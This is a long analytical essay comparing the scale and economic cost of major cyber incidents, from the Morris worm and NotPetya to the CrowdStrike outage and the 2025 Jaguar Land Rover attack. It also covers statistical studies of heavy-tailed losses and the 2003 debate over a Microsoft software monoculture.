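The Morris worm of 1988 is usually said to have infected 6,000 of the 60,000 machines on the internet, or 10%. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, about 1,400 times as many, but Microsoft put that at less than 1% of all Windows machines. That share implies a total of more than 850 million, at least 14,000 times the number of machines on the internet in 1988. To match the worm's 10%, the update would have had to crash at least 85 million.

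The figure of 6,000 began as a guess. Using the Harvard researcher's range of 1,000 to 3,000 instead, the number of machines rose between 2,800-fold and 8,500-fold, and the worm's share was between 2% and 5%. Under either estimate the number rose and the share fell, but the size of both changes is uncertain by a factor of several.

The two shares also have different kinds of denominator, and each denominator includes machines that could never have failed, because the Morris worm could not run on them or they did not have Falcon. Counting only the machines that could have failed would raise both shares. By Parametrix's figures, the outage disrupted up to about half of the Fortune 500 companies that used CrowdStrike. That is far above 1%, though it is a share of companies rather than machines.

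### Adjusting the money

US consumer prices were about 2.65 times as high in 2024 as in 1988, 1.77 times as high as in 2001, and 1.28 times as high as in 2017. World output in current dollars was roughly $19 trillion in 1988, $34 trillion in 2001, $81 trillion in 2017 and $111 trillion in 2024. Applied to the loss estimates, these figures give:

| Incident and estimate | At the time | In 2024 dollars | Per $1 million of world output |
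|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, highest estimate | $10m | $27m | $0.50 |
| Code Red, Computer Economics | $2.6bn | $4.6bn | $76 |
| WannaCry, range | $4bn–$8bn | $5.1bn–$10.2bn | $49–$99 |
| NotPetya, White House | $10bn | $12.8bn | $123 |
| NotPetya, traced losses | $3.3bn–$4.9bn | $4.2bn–$6.3bn | $41–$60 |
| CrowdStrike, 124 companies | $5.4bn | $5.4bn | $49 |

Barbosa and colleagues adjust losses with a different index, the US GDP deflator. Using it would lower the older figures a little without changing their order.

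Losses from the largest incidents have grown even relative to world output, though by less than in dollars of the time. NotPetya's $10 billion loss is 1,000 times the highest estimate for the Morris worm, but about 235 times as large as a share of world output. Some later incidents also change order under this measure. CrowdStrike's loss is twice Code Red's in dollars of the time, but Code Red's is larger as a share of output.

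That reversal is not reliable, because Computer Economics tried to cover the whole world and Parametrix covered only 124 American companies. If Code Red's lost productivity was nearer the $540 million that its measured infections suggest, it came to about $16 per million dollars of output. NotPetya's lead also depends on the White House's unexplained total, because CrowdStrike's $5.4 billion falls within the range of NotPetya's traced losses.

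Measuring a loss against world output can hide where it fell. Under the Ukrainian finance minister's boldest assumption, NotPetya cost 0.5% of the country's national income, or $5,000 per $1 million of income, about 40 times the worldwide figure.

### Why a list of famous incidents cannot prove a trend

The table is subject to survivorship bias because it includes only famous incidents, most of which became famous because they were large. The database that Barbosa and colleagues used contains more than 170,000 events, and the median direct loss that a firm reported was about $0.4 million. Readers can infer almost nothing about other incidents from the 14 in the table.

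Selection criteria that change over time can also create a false trend. The Morris worm is on every list because it was the first of its kind, but a worm that infected 3,000 machines today would get a few news stories and be forgotten. If lists include small early incidents and omit small recent ones, the listed incidents will grow over time even if the sizes of incidents never changed. Other incidents are listed for different reasons, such as the xz backdoor, which has no confirmed victims but is famous for what might have happened.

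A run of record-breaking losses is weak evidence too. Suppose that the largest loss of each year from 1988 to 2024 came from the same unchanging distribution. The first year sets a record automatically. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of being the largest so far, and so on. The expected number of records over the 37 years is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/37 ≈ 4.2

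About four incidents would therefore earn the title "largest ever" with no trend at all.

A fair test of growth would require setting the rule for including incidents in advance, for example every one that cost more than $100 million in 2024 dollars, and searching equally hard in every decade. Even then, improvements in reporting over time could look like growth.

### The Cyber Monitoring Centre

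The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), an independent British non-profit, rates incidents by a published rule. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* traces it to a dispute about insurance. In 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London required cyber policies to exclude acts of war, but it was unclear who would decide whether an attack was an act of war. Lawyers working with the insurer CFC concluded that the scale of an attack mattered more than the country behind it. The insurance industry set up the CMC, which began rating events in February 2025.

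Like the hurricane scale, the CMC's scale runs from Category 1 to Category 5, the most severe. A committee of experts led by Ciaran Martin, the founder of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets the category based on the loss to the British economy and the number of organisations affected. The loss ranges from under £100 million in Category 1 to over £5 billion in Category 5. Some accounts describe the second measure as a number of people, but the definition that IT Brew (2025) quotes counts organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations.

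Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* lists the losses that the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) counts: business interruption, data restoration, incident response, extortion, stolen funds and knock-on effects on others. The CMC leaves out fines, legal liability and effects on individuals, partly because those figures arrive late and partly because a fine moves money from one party to another. It also misses long-term losses because it aims to publish within 30 days.

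In a 2024 trial, the CMC rated the effect of the widely publicised MOVEit incident on the British economy as close to negligible. It put the ransomware attack on Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals, in Category 2 and the CrowdStrike outage in Category 3. MOVEit's low rating casts doubt on any method that multiplies the number of stolen records by a fixed price, although the rating covers only Britain and 79% of the known victims were American. The Synnovis attack delayed operations and caused blood shortages, which a purely economic scale counts only as costs.

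The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a separate scale that does include loss of life and disruption of essential services. Its numbering is reversed, so Category 1 is a national emergency on the NCSC's scale but the mildest rating on the CMC's.

The CMC also selects events by size. According to The Independent, it rates only those that might cost more than £100 million and affect several organisations. Computer Weekly gives a threshold of £100,000, but the higher figure fits better with the small number of events rated. The CMC rated two in 2025, while the NCSC had given support in 430 incidents the year before.

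The CMC counted the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as one of those two events, costing £270 million to £440 million in total. It left out Harrods, which attackers hit at about the same time. Such decisions affect any ranking, since each retailer would have looked smaller if counted separately.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The other event was the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which began on 31 August 2025. JLR shut down its computer systems, and production stopped for several weeks at its factories in Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton, which together build about 1,000 cars a day. Nearly 1,000 companies supplied JLR directly, and thousands more supplied those companies.

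On 22 October the CMC put the attack in Category 3 and estimated its cost to Britain at £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion), within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The attack affected more than 5,000 organisations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’* quotes the CMC's explanation that the wider effects came from "economic interdependencies rather than parallel compromise". In WannaCry and the CrowdStrike outage, the same failure struck many organisations directly. In this case attackers disabled one company, and its suppliers lost money because they had no buyer for their parts. More diverse software among the suppliers would not have helped them.

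Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience* reports that JLR bore more than half of the £1.9 billion. That leaves less than £950 million for the others, an average of under £190,000 each. A loss of that size could still bankrupt a small parts maker.

JLR did not comment, so a team led by two actuaries based the estimate on public information and interviews with suppliers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US amid risk of Category 5 attack* (2026). The CMC put the cost of the stoppage to JLR's British factories at £108 million a week, which official output figures roughly support. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, reported that vehicle manufacturing fell 28.6% in September and took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP. British output is about £250 billion a month, so the fall was worth about £425 million, close to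 four weeks at £108 million. However, the ONS figure covers the whole vehicle industry, and a restructuring of commercial vehicle plants contributed to the fall.

The later part of the estimate is weaker. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* explains that the CMC based its recovery forecast on JLR's restart after the first Covid lockdown and thought full production might not return until January 2026. JLR (2026) reported in February that production had returned to normal by mid-November, which suggests a lower cost. JLR could also recover about two and a half weeks of output by running at up to 120% of its usual rate for three months.

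Ilia Kolochenko of the security company ImmuniWeb told Infosecurity Magazine (*JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*) that £1.9 billion may be a small fraction of the JLR hack's eventual total, because rivals might exploit stolen trade secrets. He gave no figure, and although there is evidence that the attackers took data, there is none so far that anyone has profited from it.

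JLR's accounts do not separate the incident's effect on revenue from other causes. JLR (2026) reported that revenue for the year to March 2026 fell 20.9% to £22.9 billion, a drop of about £6 billion, but it also blamed American tariffs, weak sales in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models.

The CMC called the attack the most economically damaging cyber event to hit Britain. That may well be true, but the CMC had rated only a handful of events by then and had put the CrowdStrike outage in the same category. The loss was about 0.063% of Britain's annual output. That is about five times NotPetya's share of world output, even using the White House estimate of NotPetya's damage.

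### Choosing a measure

Someone planning repairs should count machines and ask how many need a technician's visit. Speed matters most for designing defences, as Slammer showed.

The best measure of a monoculture's danger is the share of machines running the same software within each industry that people depend on. An insurer also needs to know how many of its customers one supplier's failure could stop at the same time, including those who have never bought anything from that supplier.

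Loss as a share of world output is the fairest of these measures for comparing incidents across decades, provided that the estimates cover the same kinds of victim and are reported with their ranges. A government should instead measure loss against its own country's output, and also count disruption to essential services and harm to people. For a health service, that means counting cancelled treatments and then following up the patients to see whether they were harmed.

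## Whether the largest losses have grown

The largest losses can grow because incidents become more common, which gives more chances for a very large one, or because each incident becomes more likely to be very large. Monoculture should have the second effect, since one flaw then reaches more machines at once. The clearest evidence of this effect would be a period in which the largest losses grew while the number of incidents stayed level.

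None of the main statistical studies has found a period when losses grew but the number of reported incidents did not. Three of them, which together cover 2000 to 2019, found no growth in the size of large events. Two later studies found that losses grew considerably, but the number of reported incidents rose too. Both count losses one company at a time, so an incident that spread to more companies without costing any of them more would not appear larger in their data.

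Any such study has to account for a very heavy tail. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) examined 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, using a commercial database that Advisen compiled from news reports, official notices and other public sources. Only 4,667 of the events had a loss figure. The top 0.5% of those, about 23 losses, totaled about as much as the other 4,644. Most losses were under $2 million, but about eight were over $1 billion, and missing two or three of those eight would change the total greatly.

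### Why the record can rise when nothing changes

A power law is a simple formula for a heavy tail. It gives the chance that an event is at least as large as some size *V*:

Pr(size ≥ *V*) = (*u* / *V*)^*b*

Here *u* is the smallest size the formula covers, and the exponent *b* determines how quickly larger events become rare. Events ten times as large are a hundredth as common if *b* is 2 and a tenth as common if *b* is 1.

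Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated *b* from 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. For those that exposed more than about 70,000 records, *b* was 0.7, give or take 0.1. Breaches ten times as large were therefore about a fifth as common, since 10^−0.7 is about 0.2. For 1,000 breaches above the minimum size, the formula predicts:

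| Records in each breach | Number of breaches | Records in total |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 to 700,000 | 800 | 160 million |
| 700,000 to 7 million | 160 | 320 million |
| 7 million to 70 million | 32 | 650 million |
| 70 million to 700 million | 6 | 1.3 billion |

About two more breaches would be larger than these. Each row has a fifth as many breaches as the row above, but they are ten times as large, so the total doubles. The average size never settles, because eventually a breach outweighs most of what came before. If *b* were above 1, each row would add less to the total than the row above, and the average would settle as breaches accumulated.

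The formula also gives a rough size for the largest of *n* breaches. The expected number of breaches of at least size *V* is *n*(*u*/*V*)^*b*. Setting this to 1 and solving for *V* gives *V* = *u* × *n*^(1/*b*). With *b* at 0.7, ten times as many breaches produce a record about 27 times as large. Some new records would occur even without any trend, and with a tail this heavy, each has an even chance of being at least 2.7 times as large as the old one and a one in five chance of being at least ten times as large.

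The largest losses cannot keep growing forever, because a breach cannot expose more records than the victim holds. Maillart and Sornette found signs of such a limit. In its largest breaches, an organisation with ten times as many employees could lose about 20 times as many records. Once an intruder was inside, losing many records seemed about as likely as losing a few. If that is right, moving data into a few very large organisations raises the size of the worst breach even if each is as secure as before.

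An exponent below 1 is also a problem for insurers, who normally reduce their risk by covering many separate customers. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* that, for a class of risks with no finite average, spreading cover over more of them makes the insurer's position worse, even if the risks are independent.

### Three studies that found no growth in size

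Maillart and Sornette found that the number of breaches rose very fast until July 2006 and then levelled off. The distribution of breach sizes was the same before and after that date, so a given breach had not become more likely to be huge.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, looked for a trend in breaches that became public in the United States between 2005 and September 2015. Their list had 4,571 breaches, of which 2,253 had a count of exposed records. They separated malicious breaches, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as lost laptops. The sizes of malicious breaches fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, and those of negligent breaches fitted a skewed version of it. A log-normal distribution also has a heavy tail, but the average size eventually settles as more breaches are counted.

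They then fitted models in which the typical size of a breach rose or fell over time and compared them with one in which it stayed constant. The comparison penalised each extra term, so a trend had to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, and none did. The median stayed at 3,141 records for malicious breaches and 383 for negligent ones, and the daily number of breaches did not change either. The 214 breaches that exposed at least 500,000 records also showed no trend in size or number.

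The model by Edwards and colleagues also explained some alarming statistics of the time. The security company Symantec had reported that the number of exposed records rose 493% from 2012 to 2013, or 282% after a correction to one very large breach. In their 10,000 simulated sets of yearly totals with no trend, the total rose by that much in 17.6% of year-to-year changes.

However, their main model allowed only the typical size to change and kept the spread around it fixed, so it could have missed a tail that grew heavier while the typical breach stayed the same. The separate test of large breaches partly addresses this, but 214 cases over ten years could be too few to reveal a modest trend. The last year of data was also unusual. The health insurer Anthem lost 80 million records and the dating site Ashley Madison lost 37 million, and two breaches that large fell in the same year in only about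 1% of simulations. Edwards and colleagues could not tell whether this was chance or the start of a change.

Both studies count records, which are a poor measure of financial loss. They would miss most of the harm from a worm like Slammer, which stole no data. Edwards and colleagues cite a formula in which the cost of a breach rises with the number of records to the power of 0.76, so ten times as many records cost only about 5.8 times as much. Dividing Maillart and Sornette's exponent of 0.7 for records by 0.76 gives about 0.92 for money, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.05. It is therefore unclear whether the average loss would settle, since that requires an exponent above 1. The conversion is itself doubtful, because Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relation between the cost of an event and the number of records.

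The third study, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022), did measure losses in money. It analysed 208,037 complaints to the French gendarmerie, the police force for rural and suburban areas, between July 2015 and April 2019. About 61,000 of them reported a financial loss. Most came from individuals, and 87.5% of the losses of €500 or more were frauds. Losses above about €10,000 followed a power law with an exponent of 1.24, which means that the average loss settles as more losses are counted.

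The losses above €10,000 showed no obvious trend in size or number. The evidence for a constant number is weak, though, because there were only 46 months of data and the two statistical tests disagreed. The tests were also designed to detect a series that wanders away from any stable level, and they can miss a steady drift. We can also learn little about future incidents like NotPetya from a family's €10,000 loss to fraud.

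### Two studies that found larger losses

Barbosa and colleagues at the IMF used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate rare events such as floods. They fitted a distribution to the largest loss at any one firm in each country and year from 2012 to 2021, allowing for the size of each country's economy and its computing infrastructure.

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which CISA sponsored, covers the whole range of losses at individual organisations from 2008 to 2024, in 2024 dollars. Cyentia, a research firm, used the same database as Barbosa and colleagues, now under the Zywave name.

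| | Barbosa and colleagues | Cyentia Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Largest loss at one firm in a country in a year | Any loss at one organisation |
| Years compared | 2017 and 2021 | 2008 and 2024 |
| Median | $58 million to $141 million (2.4 times) | $190,000 to $2.9 million (15 times) |
| 90th percentile | $536 million to $2.49 billion (4.6 times) | $6.0 million to $28.5 million (4.75 times) |

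The largest loss of the year exceeds its 90th percentile in only one year in ten. By the 2021 estimate, a country should therefore expect a firm to lose about $2.5 billion or more once a decade. That loss is roughly eight times an average firm's yearly operating income.

The number of incidents also grew. Cyentia counted about 450 reported incidents a quarter in 2008 and about 3,000 in 2024. It estimated that a typical firm's chance of having at least one in a year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. Both estimates are probably too high, because they come only from firms that have had an incident at some time, but this affects the trend less. The IMF economists reported that attacks had almost doubled since before the pandemic.

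### Why the two studies differ

The two 90th percentiles rose by almost the same factor, but they measure different things over different periods. Suppose 100 companies lose money to incidents in one year and 200 in the next, and the chance of each size of loss stays the same. The 90th percentile doesn't change, with 20 companies above it instead of 10, but the largest of 200 losses will usually be larger than the largest of 100. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling the number of losses multiplies the typical maximum by about 2.7.

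A doubling of incidents could therefore account for all of the IMF's 2.4-fold rise in the median maximum. With an exponent of 0.92, it would account for a little over a twofold rise. It cannot account for the 4.6-fold rise in the 90th percentile, because in a power law extra incidents raise both percentiles by the same factor. The gap between the two percentiles depends only on the exponent. The chance that none of *n* losses exceeds *V* is about e^(−*n*(*u*/*V*)^*b*). Setting this first to 0.9 and then to 0.5, and dividing one value of *V* by the other, gives:

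90th percentile / median = 6.58^(1/*b*)

The IMF's ratio rose from 9.2 in 2017, implying an exponent of about 0.85, to 17.7 in 2021, implying about 0.66. Taken at face value, these figures show that the tail grew heavier within four years. They are the best statistical evidence that very large losses became more likely for reasons other than a rise in the number of incidents.

This is not strong evidence. The IMF economists fitted a more flexible distribution than a simple power law, so these exponents are only approximate. Ten years of data also provide only ten annual maximums for each country, so one or two enormous losses can greatly change the estimate of a one-in-ten-year event. The economists left out countries with ten or fewer incidents a year, so the results do not cover them.

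In Cyentia's data, by contrast, the 90th percentile fell from about 32 times the median in 2008 to about 10 times in 2024, because ordinary losses grew faster than large ones. The largest losses hardly grew relative to the victims' revenue. The 95th percentile was 102% of a year's revenue in 2008 and 117% in 2024, while the median rose from 0.08% to 0.65%. However, a $28.5 million loss is far below the hundreds of millions that the IMF economists were studying, so the gap between the percentiles could have narrowed while the few losses above them grew.

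The 15-fold rise in the median is also uncertain. It comes from a trend line that ends at $2.9 million in 2024, but elsewhere in the study the median loss for 2024 is $950,000, only five times the 2008 figure. The study does not explain the difference. Its recent losses also look less dramatic than the long trend, with a 95th percentile of $31.6 million for 2014 to 2023 and $40.6 million for 2024.

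Large losses from some kinds of attack fell sharply. For system intrusions, in which someone gains unauthorised access to a computer or network, the 90th percentile loss fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024, a drop Cyentia called "dramatic and curious". For ransomware it rose from $5.0 million to $27.6 million. Changes in how incidents were classified may explain part of this. Cyentia gave each incident only one type, and many break-ins that would once have ended in stolen data now end with locked files, which it would normally count as ransomware. A few very expensive breaches could also have raised the starting figure for intrusions. In 2009 thieves took 130 million card numbers from the payment company Heartland, the largest breach in Edwards and colleagues' data.

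The mix of victims changed too. The yearly chance of an incident more than doubled for firms with revenue under $100 million and fell for firms above $100 billion, by a third to a half because different parts of the study give different figures. Small firms usually have smaller losses, so their growing share of incidents holds down the overall loss percentiles and may hide some growth in losses among large firms, where the worst losses occur.

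### Reporting

Governments introduced new disclosure rules over the period, and the IMF economists acknowledge that better reporting may explain part of the rise in their counts. Which events a study includes matters as much. Shevchenko and colleagues found about 4,800 events in the database for 2008, while Cyentia's rate of 450 a quarter is about 1,800 for the year. Cyentia probably left out many privacy violations, such as companies collecting data or contacting people without permission. The IMF economists also excluded these violations, which made up 2,049 of the 4,667 losses that Shevchenko and colleagues studied.

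Reporting affects the size of recorded losses less predictably. Companies now disclose many minor accidents that they would once have kept private, and Cyentia found a growing cluster of small losses, mostly from accidental leaks. These lower the percentiles, so losses from comparable incidents may have grown faster than the percentiles have. Fines have the opposite effect because the IMF economists count them as direct losses, so a new privacy law can raise the recorded loss from the same incident without any change in the damage.

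A very large loss is harder to hide, especially at a listed company, so changes in reporting should affect a trend in yearly maximums less than a trend in counts. Late reports are still a problem. Shevchenko and colleagues saw the number of events fall after 2016 in every sector and attributed this to reporting delays. In Cyentia's later copy of the database, the number levels off in the middle of the decade, then rises again from about 2019. Lawsuits and repairs can also leave the final cost unknown for years. A late report can only raise a past year's maximum, so the IMF's figure for 2021 may prove too low.

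Losses reported in the news are typically much larger than those in the insurance database. For 2024, Cyentia compared its own data with incidents from Feedly, a service that monitors news and other online sources. The median loss in Feedly's collection was $28.5 million, 30 times the $950,000 median in the database. Journalists seldom write about a $50,000 loss, so comparing old insurance data with recent news coverage would greatly exaggerate any growth.

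### One incident, many companies

These data rarely add up one incident's losses across all its victims, which is a larger problem for the monoculture question. The database has two categories for events that are too widespread to assign to one organisation or that hit many companies or people, but these contain only 12 of the 4,667 losses. The rest are recorded mainly as losses at particular organisations. Barbosa and colleagues also describe their figures as losses to firms, and Cyentia compares each loss with the victim's revenue.

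Measuring losses per company instead of per incident can reverse a trend. Suppose a flaw costs one company $500 million, and five years later another flaw costs 100 companies $50 million each. The total loss from an incident has grown tenfold, to $5 billion, but the largest loss at one company has fallen by 90%. Monoculture and shared suppliers are expected to cause this kind of growth, in which more companies fail together.

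A method that looks only for the largest loss at one firm would probably record just Delta's $500 million from the CrowdStrike outage, less than a tenth of the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated. For the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the same method would record more than half of the cost as one loss, because the carmaker bore that share itself.

NotPetya's share of the losses in the data also depends on which estimate the database used. The eight listed companies that the Federal Reserve economists studied reported losses of $1.8 billion in total, the largest being Merck's $670 million. Shevchenko and colleagues' averages for each type of event imply total losses of about $50 billion in their data. If the database used the companies' figures, NotPetya would make up less than 4% of that total. If it used the White House's estimate of $10 billion instead, the share would be about 17%.

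NotPetya makes up a much larger share of losses within its own category. The database groups worms and other malware with break-ins that disrupt networks, and the 181 losses of this type add up to about $3.4 billion. The eight companies' losses from NotPetya would be more than half of that. Shevchenko and colleagues also found that the category had a high share of all losses in 2017, which fits with the attack happening that year. The attack cannot be under extortion, despite its false ransom demand, because the 137 losses there add up to only about $70 million.

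The IMF's method divides an incident even further because it takes a separate maximum for each country. NotPetya may have caused the largest loss of 2017 in both the United States and Denmark, through Merck and Maersk. The model would then record one attack as two separate maximums, with nothing to show that both companies lost their computers to the same program on the same day.

A better test would combine the records of each incident's victims before looking for a trend. Cyentia has studied the largest incidents of 2015 to 2019 and was preparing an update for the next five years when it published its 2025 study. Comparing the original study with the update could show whether the largest incidents have grown, if both group victims in the same way and include losses that companies reported late.

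## The 2003 report on Microsoft's monopoly and the replies to it

In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, seven security specialists argued that the dominance of Microsoft's software put whole countries at risk. Biologists had already made a comparison with disease. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a letter from early 2002 in which they warned that an "electronic monoculture" increased the risk of contagion. But the security specialists asked governments to intervene against Microsoft specifically, and one of them lost his job.

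### From dependence to a 50% limit

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, started from the fact that power grids, banks and emergency services could no longer work without networked computers. Attackers often use hijacked computers, so every poorly protected machine that joins the internet adds to the computing power they can use. The report put the growth of total computing power at a factor of 2.7 a year, though its own assumptions (50% more machines a year and a doubling of power every 18 months) give about 2.4.

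They then argued that one attack could threaten a whole society by hitting a unique and indispensable computer, such as one that runs flight control, or by spreading from machine to machine without limit. A government can protect its few unique computers with money and staff, but it cannot do the same for millions of home and office machines, whose owners have the least skill. An attack spreads most easily among these machines when they all have the same flaws, and only a mixture of different systems would stop it.

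The argument focused on Microsoft because Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. Geer and colleagues said the company kept its customers by tying its programs together through complex, undocumented connections that rivals could not copy. A firm that wanted to leave Windows still needed Microsoft Office to exchange documents with everyone else.

The report also blamed the flaws in Microsoft's code on its complexity, and this is the weakest part of the argument. It assumed that complexity rises with the square of the amount of code. Because Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones, the report inferred that they had 15 to 35 times as many flaws, without counting any. Its damage figures were just as weak. It cited an estimate of nearly $30 billion for one email worm, SoBig, which is three times the White House's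 later estimate for NotPetya.

The argument against monoculture would hold even if Microsoft's code were no worse than anyone else's. Peter Gutmann, one of the report's seven authors, told the NZ Herald, "If everyone was using Linux we'd have the same problem."

The 2003 report's central proposal was that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in a government. It also called for Microsoft to publish the details that other companies needed to make compatible products, and to hold back each new version of Office for Windows until equivalent Linux and Mac versions were ready. It opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system business and an applications business, because that would only create two monopolies.

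The equation for Code Red shows roughly what such a limit could do. If it had halved the number of vulnerable servers to about 180,000, the worm's *K* would have fallen from 1.8 to 0.9 an hour. Starting from one machine, the worm would have infected about 110,000 servers in 14 hours instead of nearly all 359,000. The limit would also have halved the number of Slammer's victims, but it would barely have slowed that worm.

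### Geer's dismissal

Dan Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a Massachusetts security consultancy whose clients included Microsoft. The report came out on Wednesday 24 September. Geer told reporters that day that he worked for @stake but was giving his own opinions. On Thursday the company announced that his last day had been Tuesday.

*@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (Fisher, 2003) reports that @stake said it had not known about the paper until publication and denied any pressure from Microsoft. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the CTO's last day, which was before the paper came out. In Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003), unnamed sources say the company backdated the dismissal to distance itself from the report. An unnamed @stake official said the problem was not the content but "ethics and respect for clients". Chris Wysopal,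 the company's head of research, agreed that diversity was a sound principle but thought the report one-sided.

Geer told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that he had often said similar things in speeches without trouble. He thought nobody could ever establish whether Microsoft had been involved in his dismissal, and that a company so powerful might not have needed to make a phone call. He had asked nine academics to sign the report, and said all of them found it "too hot for their position". One of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, gave other reasons for declining but called the dismissal dangerous intimidation.

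Microsoft denied any part in the decision, and nobody has produced evidence that it was involved. @stake had its own motive, since it could have lost Microsoft as a client.

Each side also questioned the other's independence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle, published the report and wrote its introduction. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* says that the association commissioned it, but the authors and the association's president said in 2003 that the seven had written it on their own initiative, without payment. Microsoft was a founding member of Americans for Technology Leadership, one of the report's loudest critics.

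### What diversity costs and how much is available

Replying to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft argued that diversity raises costs. He gave the example of airlines, which standardise their aircraft to make them cheaper to buy, run and repair, even though a defect in one type could then ground more of the fleet. The analyst firm RedMonk (2003) added that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both. Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, later agreed with much of this, arguing in 2010 that one system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know them less well.

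These are good reasons for a single company to standardise, but the 50% limit applied to industries. Half the airlines could run only Windows and the other half only Linux, and no airline would need expertise in both. That would protect passengers as a group from a complete stoppage, but it would not protect any one airline. A government is a single organisation in many respects, so it would bear more of the cost of running both systems itself.

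Diversity can also be cheap when a company uses it only where it matters most. After NotPetya, Maersk needed a protected copy of its network's records, not a second operating system.

Another objection is that there are too few alternatives. Bradner (2004) thought a company would struggle to find more than three operating systems for its personal computers, and called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". Schneier wrote that two systems are little better than one, which is too strong if their flaws are independent. With the 10% yearly chance of a fatal flaw used earlier, two equal groups of machines running different systems would have only a 1% chance of both failing in the same year. However, the chance of losing at least half of the machines would rise from 10% with one system to 19% with two.

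In 2003 the security specialist Marcus Ranum said that computers running the same system still differ in their settings and protection, a point Perrow later made too. Schneier later cited the Storm worm as an example, since it infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Geer answered Ranum in a 2004 debate with Microsoft's security strategist, Scott Charney. In his text for the debate, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004), he said that machines form a monoculture if they share enough flaws, even if they are not identical.

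The incidents support Ranum's argument where an attack had to get in from outside. Settings that differed between suppliers protected some machines from the Morris worm, and firewalls protected many from WannaCry. But the incidents support Geer's argument where a trusted supplier delivered the fault. CrowdStrike's update crashed machines with every kind of firewall and configuration, because none of those differences blocked the update.

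### Attackers who prepare for more than one system

Charney rejected the comparison with nature because attackers, unlike crop diseases, plan ahead. An attacker who faces two systems can write an exploit for each. The Morris worm carried versions of itself for two kinds of computer, and the Nimda worm of 2001 could use any of five flaws. Geer and colleagues cited Nimda as a warning about Windows, but a worm that can carry five exploits for one company's products could also carry one for each of five companies' products.

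Each extra exploit still takes work, so diversity makes an attack harder without ruling it out. WannaCry and NotPetya attacked only Windows, but the attackers may not have needed to target other systems.

This objection does not apply to accidents, because nobody is using a faulty update to break into other systems. The digital rights group EFF (2024) points to a CrowdStrike update in April 2024 that disrupted computers running two versions of Linux, which hardly anyone noticed. The July update crashed Windows machines but did not affect Linux, so the two systems did not fail at the same time.

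### One locked-down configuration

In 2007 the US Air Force required all new desktop computers to run almost exactly the same versions of the same software, the opposite of what Geer and colleagues had recommended. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop for the Air Force on the risk. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports their finding that the Air Force should go ahead with the requirement.

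Birman and Schneider's advice depends on how an attacker gets in. Some attacks exploit mistakes in how a computer was set up. Experts can prepare one configuration carefully and lock it, but in a very mixed network some machines are probably set up incorrectly. Birman and Schneider thought these configuration attacks were probably the most common, but the workshop had no data to confirm it.

Attackers would then turn to programming errors, to which a monoculture is most vulnerable because the same error can be exploited on every machine. Diversity helps least against an attacker who breaks into one machine and uses its trusted status to reach others on the same network. Such an attacker can choose the easiest machine to enter, and a mixed network offers more choice, as the ten types did in the 1,000-machine example.

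Few of the largest incidents began with a configuration mistake by one administrator. Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all exploited programming errors. Birman and Schneider may still be right that configuration mistakes are common. Mistakes that differ from machine to machine tend to let attackers into one machine at a time, which causes many small incidents. Locking the configuration would then reduce the number of incidents but leave the largest as large as before, or make them larger.

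NotPetya's spread inside Maersk was the kind of attack on trust that Birman and Schneider feared, because a password from one machine gave access to thousands of others. But it also helped NotPetya that the machines all ran Windows, since the standard administration tools it used worked on every one. Their remedy of limiting how much the machines on a network trust one another would have helped Maersk whichever operating systems it used.

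They also warned that shared standards are a kind of monoculture, because a flaw in a widely used standard could affect every system that follows it. Wysopal had made a similar point in 2003 when he said that nobody "ripped out" TCP/IP, the internet's basic communication rules, because of its problems. Geer replied in 2004 that a standard lets separately written programs work together, so the danger lies in everyone using the same program to implement it. Heartbleed supports his argument, because several encryption libraries that followed the same standard as OpenSSL did not have the flaw.

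### Varying copies of the same program

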